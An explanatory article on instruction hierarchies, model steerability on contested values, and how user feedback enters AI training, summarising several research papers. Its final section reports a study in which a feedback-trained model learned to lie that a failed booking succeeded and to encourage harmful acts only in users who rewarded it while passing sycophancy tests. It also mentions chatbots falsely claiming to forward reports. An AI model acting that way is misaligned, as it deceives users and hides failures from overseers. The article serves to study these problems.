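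However, an instruction about tone isn't an instruction to give false praise. Truthfulness is the default until somebody explicitly changes it, and OpenAI tells its models to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. The operator presumably wants beginners to keep writing, not to stay unaware of their mistakes. Under the Spec, the best reply would probably point out kindly that the ending makes no sense.

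Claude should reach nearly the same answer. Under the constitution, users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback, but the developer of an app for beginners has an obvious reason to rule it out. Claude should then be gentle without hiding the story's faults, because the constitution calls for it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It should also tell the user that it can't be as harsh as they want, so that they can take the story to another assistant.

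The two documents might lead to different results if the operator told the model to call every story ready to publish. Anthropic doesn't let operators use Claude to deceive users against their interests. Under OpenAI's Spec, a developer can explicitly override the truthfulness default, though other rules, such as the one against hidden agendas, might still prevent the lie.

The user normally can't see the operator's instruction. Unless the model mentions it, a gentle reply looks like an ordinary failure to follow the prompt, and the user may keep rewording a request that isn't supposed to work in that app.

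### Do models follow the ranking?

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and training can't cover every situation. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios and reported that newer models broadly did better than older ones. A small part of that improvement came from judging old models by recent rules.

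Independent tests on simple conflicts have been less encouraging. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models often failed to put system instructions ahead of user instructions, even when the two conflicted only over formatting.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a more detailed test, using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose and answering in JSON, a data format. The researchers put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, and used code to check which one each reply followed. When eight open-weight models received only one of the instructions, they all followed it at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the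 highest-scoring model.

A model might follow the system prompt just because it comes first. To separate order from authority, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, and calculated:

system authority = share following the system prompt − share following the first instruction when both come from the user

If a model follows the system prompt in 70% of conflicts, but follows the first of two conflicting instructions 50% of the time when both come from the user, its score is +0.20.

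| Model | System authority |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

The models with clearly negative scores gave an instruction less weight when it came from the system prompt. Gemma-3-27B probably scored near zero because its input format has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software pastes that text into the user's message. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the larger ones gave the system prompt more authority.

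Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which almost always followed the user's instruction. Using activations from just before the model began its reply, a simple classifier predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80%. This suggests that the model represents the outcome of the conflict before it replies, even though it rarely resolves the conflict as a developer would want.

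Shifting those activations raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. Using the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. Researchers may therefore be able to read a model's choice from its activations without knowing how to change it.

All eight models were open-weight, and the conflicts were about format and style, not safety. The results don't show how often the latest ChatGPT or Claude models break their companies' rankings. But they suggest that the same request for bluntness could succeed in one app and fail in another with identical operator instructions, just because the apps use different models.

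### Steering on contested values

Models also differ in how far users can shift their positions on questions where people deeply disagree. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and gave them to eleven models. GPT-4.1 rated the written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

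Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, averages ran from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, although the machine translation is less reliable there. A user can therefore get a different answer on human rights by changing language, without asking for a different point of view.

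The researchers then used the system prompt to make each model a "staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. Their steerability score is the gap between the average ratings under the two prompts. A model that averaged 2 as the defender of rights and 4 as the defender of government would score 2. Like Miehling and colleagues' index, the score measures how far a prompt moves a model, not how precisely.

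Samway and colleagues found that the two prompts substantially shifted the models' responses. A large shift could mean that a model plays roles well, or that it has no firm position on the right in question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

In conversation, people often mention their opinion without asking the model to adopt it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond, using 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They had each of six models choose a side several times and treated the usual choice as the model's own position. Then, in fresh chats, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who faced the decision personally.

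Two AI judges scored how strongly each reply supported one side, from −4 to +4, with positive numbers for the model's own side. Let a be the score when the user leans towards that side and b the score when the user leans the other way:

- influence of the model's position = (a + b) ÷ 2
- influence of the user's position = (a − b) ÷ 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's has an influence of 4. A model that scores +3 and +1 has influences of 2 and 1, so its own position affects its scores more than the user's does.

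When asked, all six models argued for either side almost perfectly. They differed greatly from one another when a user discussed a public policy question and mentioned a leaning. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. Since every model could argue either side, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, deliberate or not.

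Across all topics, models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the model's choice, and in 16% when the user agreed. About 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had a view. Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

"View" may be too strong a word for a choice that the researchers forced the model to make. When forced to choose, Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4% of the policy questions, compared with 73% for Muse, so their similar refusals to give a verdict hide a strong position far more often in Muse's case. The researchers also turned reasoning off or to its minimum, and replies in the finished apps could differ.

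Following the user's politics seems to go against OpenAI's rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. GPT-5.6 is older than that wording, but objectivity was already a default that only an explicit instruction could change.

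### How steerable should models be?

Fixed limits are easiest to justify when they protect people outside the conversation. If a user asks for help to hurt a neighbour, the neighbour cannot object, so a rule that the user could switch off would offer the neighbour no protection. Some users also need protection from their own requests. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, which would offer little protection if a 14-year-old could ask ChatGPT to ignore them.

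The opposing worry is that a few companies are choosing values for a billion people. Pradhan and colleagues cite work that calls it "algorithmic paternalism" when a system replaces the user's judgment with its own on a question with no right answer. OpenAI shares some of this concern, arguing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society. It therefore keeps few rules fixed and lets people change the rest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the new balance.

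The worry about imposed values seems weaker for fixed rules than for defaults. People with very different politics can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help build a nerve agent, but disagree about how it should discuss abortion when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective. OpenAI can reply that users are free to change a default, but they have to notice it first, and Pradhan and colleagues' results suggest that replies often contain little sign of it.

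One proposal is to build models that can work within many value systems. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, faithfully adopt whichever perspective the user chooses, or give answers in the same proportions as a particular population does. If users could choose the perspective, a Catholic and a secular humanist could each ask about assisted dying and get advice that starts from their own beliefs.

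Critics reply that full steerability would let each user build their own echo chamber. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a model that adopts the user's position never tests it, so the user can become more confident without encountering a new argument. They also cite evidence that sycophantic systems make people more dependent on those systems and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

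OpenAI's requirement for an explicit request is a partial answer. Models that followed it would not drift into agreement just because a user had mentioned how they vote. But a user could still save an instruction telling the model to argue from the user's politics in every chat, and refusing that request would bring back the charge of paternalism. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec suggest a middle course. The model can raise information or consequences that the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision.

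Warning users may not be enough either. In research that Pradhan and colleagues cite, telling people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

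## What happens to a rating or report after it is sent?

A user who can't get the right answer with a prompt or a setting can still rate the reply or report it to the provider. Most providers publish little about what they do next. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account in *CharacterFlywheel*. At Meta, they trained the model behind AI characters that people create, share and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

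The team produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025 and held a large public launch on 29 July 2024, just after version 7. It wanted more people to chat with the characters, and to chat more, so it valued ratings mainly as clues to what keeps people talking. A company that sells an assistant for office work might use ratings differently.

### From a chat to the training data

Suppose someone gives a character's reply a thumbs-up. Meta logs the reaction and the conversation. The product generates far more conversations than the team can train on, so software thins them out in three steps:

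1. Privacy and safety filters remove material that fails their checks.
2. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The software then discards prompts that nearly duplicate others. Meta doesn't disclose what share it keeps.
3. Quotas balance the rest. At least 10% of the samples must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no single character can account for more than 3%. Meta also balances the samples by language, region, length of conversation and what the user was trying to do.

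Any of these steps can eliminate a rating for reasons unrelated to its merit. For example, the chat may have contained someone's phone number or resembled another chat that the software kept. The safety filter may remove some of the conversations that users had most reason to complain about, although Meta has people review characters that users report.

The remaining conversations go to paid annotators, who see the character's description, the conversation and the latest reply, but apparently not the user's rating. They pick the more engaging of two replies, rewrite poor replies, and answer set questions, such as whether a reply refused a harmless request. An annotator could therefore prefer a lively reply that the user disliked because it got a fact wrong.

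Annotators also disagree about what is engaging, even when they have training and guidelines, so a single opinion is noisy evidence. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained models to predict their choices. The best of the models that scored replies one at a time matched 71% of the choices on which all three people agreed, but only 60% of choices taken from one annotator at random.

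### What a thumbs-up does

The annotators' choices train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores sets the probability that an annotator would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the model predicts that an annotator would choose A about 62% of the time. These scores were the main signal in the later training.

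Users' reactions train separate models. One predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and others predict a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written comment. A thumbs-up is therefore one example from which a model learns to predict which replies will get a thumbs-up, rather than a direct reward for the reply the user rated.

Meta tried all five predictions but used only two, continuation and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. In this process, called rejection sampling, a model writes several new replies to a real user's prompt. The reward models score them, and the best one enters the training data if its score is high enough. The next version may therefore learn from the user's question and a reply that the user never saw.

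A thumbs-down had even less influence by this route, because Meta didn't use the models that predicted thumbs-downs and written comments. These ratings and comments could still matter if they helped staff notice a fault, since the training data also included examples the team had gathered to fix particular problems.

Nie and colleagues found four reasons not to train the chatbot directly on predicted reactions:

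- Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead. A model trained on their ratings would favour long answers over useful questions.
- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and goodbyes are common. This could teach a model to flatter, a problem that also affected OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict the rating by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
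- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the predictions too much, so a poor reply could score well because the previous ones had been good.

In a small study, however, predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. These signals seem more dependable for comparing versions than as a training target, because training exploits their flaws.

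Ratings can also go out of date. When the team tested its reward models on annotators' live chats from later months, the models predicted the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Training on the new data raised this to 61% to 67%. In an A/B test, active users chatted 10.6% more with a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest version's users than with one trained on older prompts. Feedback on a model that Meta has already replaced is probably worth less.

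### Testing, and the failure of version 12

After training, the team compares the new version with the old one using standard tests, reward-model scores and measures such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. A promising version then goes to real users in a week-long A/B test, with typically 10% of traffic getting the new version and 10% the current one. The main results are percentage lifts:

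lift = 100 × (average with the new version ÷ average with the current version − 1)

If people with the new version chat on an average of 2.2 days a week and the others on 2.0, the lift is 10%. Meta calculates one lift for how regularly people use the characters (breadth) and another for how much active users chat (depth). In eight tests after the public launch, each measure rose in seven, and both rose in six. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

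Neither measure shows whether Meta has fixed a particular fault that users complained about. A version that solved someone's problem in two messages instead of ten could score worse.

Version 12, from November 2024, showed how the process can go wrong. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated.

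They then set a limit of 65% for this kind of win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They reported that later versions kept to it, but in their own results version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and also had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning than a high win rate alone, though one failure is little evidence for either rule.

Even when a rating influences a new version, the user has to wait for it. Meta's releases after the launch came three to six weeks apart. Some products, including the coding tool Cursor, get new versions much more often.

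### Did users' ratings make the characters easier to steer?

The models got much better at following instructions. Their score on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, rose from 59.2% for version 2 to 84.8% for version 7. But the whole rise came between March and July 2024, before the public launch, when the team relied mainly on internal testing and annotators. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of the thumbs ratings that millions of users gave later.

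The researchers also measured how often characters broke the instructions in their own descriptions in chats where testers mildly challenged them. That rate fell from 26.6% for version 2 to 5.8% for version 8. On a broader set of tests covering all the versions, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Nie and colleagues credit the improvement to annotators, who marked violations and rewrote the replies.

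No experiment separated the annotators' contribution from the rest of the process, which included general training data from Meta's Llama models. A better starting model may also have helped, since scores on a general-knowledge test rose eight points between versions 2 and 3. On IFEval, version 7 still scored slightly below the ordinary Llama model it came from, which got 87.5%.

Problems in live chats led to some specific repairs. The characters sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English. The team collected examples from live traffic, trained on them and added comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. In broader measurements, version 15 matched users' Hindi 86% of the time, up from 62% for version 13. The paper doesn't mention whether anyone's complaint prompted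 this work.

### How much can one rating count?

Meta doesn't publish how many ratings it receives or uses, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a provider gets 1 million ratings, filtering and sampling leave 20,000, and every rating has the same chance of selection. Then:

chance of using one rating = 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2%

If the provider uses a rating, it is one example among 20,000, or 0.005% of the total. If each rating has a 2% chance of being used, someone who rates 50 answers has about a 64% chance that at least one is used (1 − 0.98^50), but each rating still has very little influence.

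A fault is more likely to remain in the data if many people rate it. Suppose a provider keeps a random 2% of one million ratings. If 100,000 of the ratings concern one fault, about 2,000 of them will remain, and they will still make up about a tenth of the data. If only 100 people rate a rare but serious fault, the provider can expect to keep two of their ratings, and there is a 13% chance that it keeps none.

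Real companies don't sample purely at random. Removing near-duplicates gives common complaints less weight and may help preserve unusual ones. Quotas can also limit how much of the sample concerns one popular cause. If all 100,000 of those ratings were about one popular character, a cap like Meta's 3% would limit them to 600 in a sample of 20,000. A campaign to get thousands of people to press the same button could therefore have less effect than its organisers expect.

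### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with feedback

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable accounts of how they process ratings and reports, but their help pages explain what they collect and may use. In both ChatGPT and Gemini, rating a reply can override the user's choice to keep chats out of training.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that, when "Keep Activity" is off, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps. Someone who rates a recipe in the evening might also send a medical question from that morning. Anthropic doesn't combine feedback with the user's other chats, and it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the conversation.

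Work accounts follow different rules. Google does not use feedback from business customers to train the models behind its Workspace AI tools, but does use it to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features. Anthropic doesn't train on business conversations by default, but may do so after an employee clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies can turn these buttons off for their staff.

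| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from a personal account | May send the whole conversation to training, even after an opt-out | May send the whole conversation to training | May send up to 24 hours of chats if "Keep Activity" is off |
| Rating from a work account | No training unless the organisation opts in | May send the whole conversation to training | No training of the models behind Workspace AI tools |
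| How long the company keeps feedback | No period given in its article on training data | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years for personal accounts, 18 months for work accounts |

Messages other than ratings and reports can also become training data. OpenAI may use conversations with its support service to improve its models if the user's training setting is on. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company may use it to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has not agreed to ordinary training. According to its retention rules, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

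Google has people review some Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. As at Meta, the model may learn from a reviewer's idea of a good reply, which might not be what the user wanted. Once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user later deletes the chat.

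### Reporting harm, and getting a reply

The thumbs-down button used for ratings often also leads to the form for reporting something serious. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Anthropic's *Report a concern Australian DIS standard compliance* explains that the thumbs-down button also starts the reporting process in Claude. Anthropic accepts safety reports by email as well and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. A useful report would therefore include the full conversation and the model's name as well as the offending sentence.

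OpenAI promises in its *Report Content* form to acknowledge receiving a report. If it acts on a violation, it notifies the owner of the content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will also tell the person who made the report, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action.

This process works best for reports about other people. The actions that OpenAI lists include closing accounts, sending warnings and blocking shared content. If ChatGPT itself wrote something harmful in a private chat, there may be no offending account to close, and none of the listed actions would change the model. Reports about faulty sources are an exception. OpenAI's Model Quality team may review the reported websites and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies on them less, which could change later answers without retraining.

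Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes how trained teams review feedback, but doesn't promise a reply. Privacy protections may partly explain why replies are rare. For example, once Anthropic has detached a rating from the user's ID, it would be hard to tell the user what changed.

The best figure on replies is old, from a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Of the 152 who had sent OpenAI written comments through the chat window, only 11.2%, or about 17 people, had heard back, though most who did were satisfied with the response. Almost half of the 152 neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing, perhaps because they had no way to tell.

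When people don't know what happens to their feedback, they guess. In *How does the Feedback really work?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user warned that negative ratings lower an account's standing and could put it at risk. Others called this preposterous and asked for evidence, which nobody supplied. Anyone who believed the warning would have a good reason never to report a fault.

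### What a thumbs button can't express

A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, rude, biased or too long. It is also the easiest kind of feedback to give. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29% had written a comment.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design also limits what people think feedback is for. ChatGPT's buttons collect one person's judgment of one answer. A group can't use them to discuss a problem and send a joint response, and users couldn't revise a rating after learning something new. People affected by ChatGPT who don't use it can't rate it. A teacher worried about its effect on pupils' essays would have to start a chat and rate an answer, which isn't what the teacher wants to comment on.

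Respondents who wrote comments mostly wanted to help develop AI, describe their own use of ChatGPT or report technical faults. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. The button's design may have encouraged this focus on performance, but the survey results don't prove it, because the same people might have had that focus with a different form. They were mostly young men, and many had experience with AI tools, so they may not be typical of today's users.

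The paper proposes that companies hold continuing discussions with the public about what these systems are for, since rating answers leaves that decision with the company. Such discussions would address the teacher's concern much better than a thumbs-down. They could hardly replace the thumbs-down button, though, because they would be a slow way to find out that ChatGPT has started giving the wrong date.

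Better feedback forms could solve some of the smaller problems. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, looked at 40 popular products with AI features, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The researchers, from Berkeley and eBay, studied the forms in the other 32, asked 24 eBay specialists to assess a selection of products, and tested their own design with 13 eBay users.

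Everyone in the user tests noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when the buttons were below the answer, but some didn't use them when the imagined problem was serious. They saw the buttons as a simple vote and looked for a "report" option in a menu. Some participants wanted to report the problem to the chatbot itself, which is risky because chatbots have falsely claimed to pass reports on.

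The wording of existing forms was often unhelpful too. Some offered labels such as "overactive refusal" or "being lazy", which make more sense to developers than to customers. Others had categories for accuracy and tone but none for bias or harm, so users might not realise that the company wanted to hear about those problems.

Most of the forms also didn't explain what would happen to the feedback, who would see it, or whether it would affect only that user's results or everyone's. When there was a privacy notice, it often appeared after the user had clicked the thumb icon, when the product might already have sent the rating. Only two of the 13 test participants mentioned that a form might send data other than what they had typed and the exchange that had gone wrong.

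Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, adding a separate "Report a problem" option, and offering both preset categories and a text box. They also suggest letting people withdraw feedback, linking to customer support, and explaining how the company will use what it receives. Several participants thought that categories would help a complaint reach the right team and that a written comment would supply the details. But the participants were responding to imagined problems, and nobody tested whether the new form led eBay to fix more faults.

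One recommendation is to thank users and assure them that the company will take their feedback seriously, even if it is unlikely to reply. Participants said that a form designed specifically for AI made them more confident that eBay would try to resolve problems. A company could gain that confidence with a better form without changing how it handles reports.

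## What happens when a model is trained on user feedback?

A complaint that passes a provider's filters may still teach a model nothing useful. A user who objects to the cheese in a pasta recipe may have found a mistake, or may be vegan. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with implicit feedback, such as when a user rephrases a question or points out an error in the next message, because people give it without being asked.

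### Does feedback contain anything to learn from?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors compare anonymous models. In the conversations the team labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

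User praise was a questionable training signal. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because people tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. A model trained on praised answers would learn from those answers too.

The team therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to users' questions, either from scratch or after reading the old reply and the user's complaint about it. The researchers trained two small open models on these replies, and GPT-4 scored the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

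| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random questions, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Questions that led to a complaint, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same kind of questions, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

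Of the three training methods, using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Mistral still improved a lot on WildBench, but it was learning from a much stronger model, and it improved more without the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

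In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that user feedback contains information that the usual tests miss. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. Another model, which could see the feedback, judged whether each new version had fixed the fault. On 1,000 examples from real chats, feedback raised the share of answers judged fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

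The researchers also planted faults in good answers, so that they knew exactly what needed fixing. One example was a database command for deleting inactive accounts. The altered version left out the condition, so it would have deleted every account. For some of these faults, the team varied how much the feedback revealed and measured the share that each model repaired:

| What the feedback revealed | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
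|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is roughly what a provider gets from a thumbs-down. It helped both models, but an explanation of how to fix the fault helped about three times as much.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In real chats where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. In the other cases it preferred the unrepaired answer or called a tie. A judge often overlooks the same faults that a similar model can't find by itself. The judge also seemed to favour changes of style, while feedback led to more changes of substance.

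This could explain part of the earlier result. When Liu and colleagues' automatic scorer was given only the original question, it chose the reply written with the complaint over the one written from scratch in 19% of comparisons. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The complaint evidently contained information that the scorer couldn't infer from the question.

Some user feedback reflects a personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. They left out the rest, which would include an objection a user raised because they were vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, so their models may have learned some users' tastes as general rules.

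The two papers aren't fully comparable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved answers by prompting and didn't train a model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. WildBench also tests models on new questions, so the low scores there may reflect answers that really were worse. The 89% and 53% are less reliable than they look, because human and automatic verdicts about what counted as a repair agreed only weakly on a sample of real chats. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted faults.

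### Two ways to learn from ordinary conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried to use personal preferences instead of discarding them, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were second attempts that included feedback, while only 1.25% were praise.

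In the first version of RLHI, a model uses the user's next message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply. Software discards rewrites that score lower than the original, along with other poor examples. Training then makes the new reply more likely relative to the old one. The software also summarises each user's past chats in a short "persona", which might note a liking for numbers and evidence, and includes it with the question. The model can then learn to give a certain kind of answer to the kind of user who wants it, but not to everybody.

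The second version handles questions that had no follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each, a reward model uses the persona to score them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair.

To test both versions, the researchers held back conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 compare each new reply with ChatGPT's original one. The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, won 32.5% of the comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training with persona-based rewards. Ten people also compared replies, and they preferred the trained models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

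Feedback accounted for less than half of that gain. A control model trained on rewrites made without the old reply or the user's comments won 46.3%, so the comments added about six points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test not tied to particular users, the difference almost disappeared (35.2% against 34.7%). The comments seem to have helped mainly with pleasing the users who wrote them, which fits with about half of real feedback being personal.

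RLHI also depended heavily on filtering. Without it, the gain from rewrites on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that raw feedback is noisy. But the filter relies on a reward model, and if reward models miss the same faults as other automatic judges, the filter may be discarding some of the most valuable rewrites.

Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. For a general model, a first correction from a new user is probably more useful than another from someone who has already given many.

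A simpler method needs no rewrites and no reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, call it self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The software adds this complaint to the context as a hint, then has the same model recalculate how likely each token of its original reply would have been:

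A = ln(P(token | conversation, user's next message) ÷ P(token | conversation))

Training makes the token more likely in that situation if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1. Then A is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, A for that token is only about +0.05. Training therefore strongly discourages the extra words and barely changes the probability of the answer, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole reply.

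If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change. In another example, a user gets a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. The values of A are close to zero throughout, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set chosen because they contained feedback, and separately on about 14,000 chosen at random.

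| Test | Before training | Chats with feedback | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the chats contain feedback, the gains are small but appear on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Both models were trained on complaints about older GPT models, and a provider might get better results by using complaints about its own model.

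SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match. However, real people are less consistent than simulated users. A provider would also need to keep separate weights, or at least a separate add-on, for each account, whereas today's custom instructions only add text.

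Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from malicious ones, so a user could gradually train a model towards unsafe behaviour. Ordinary logs already contain messages that could have this effect, such as praise for answers that broke the rules.

### Learning to win approval

A model rewarded for user approval can earn more of it by hiding a failure or encouraging a bad idea. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before OpenAI had trouble with real users' ratings.

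In one study, researchers trained Llama-3-8B on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the assistant supported them, so the model learned to encourage these users.

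Not everyone would reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from background details, and it encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. After this training, the model's average scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

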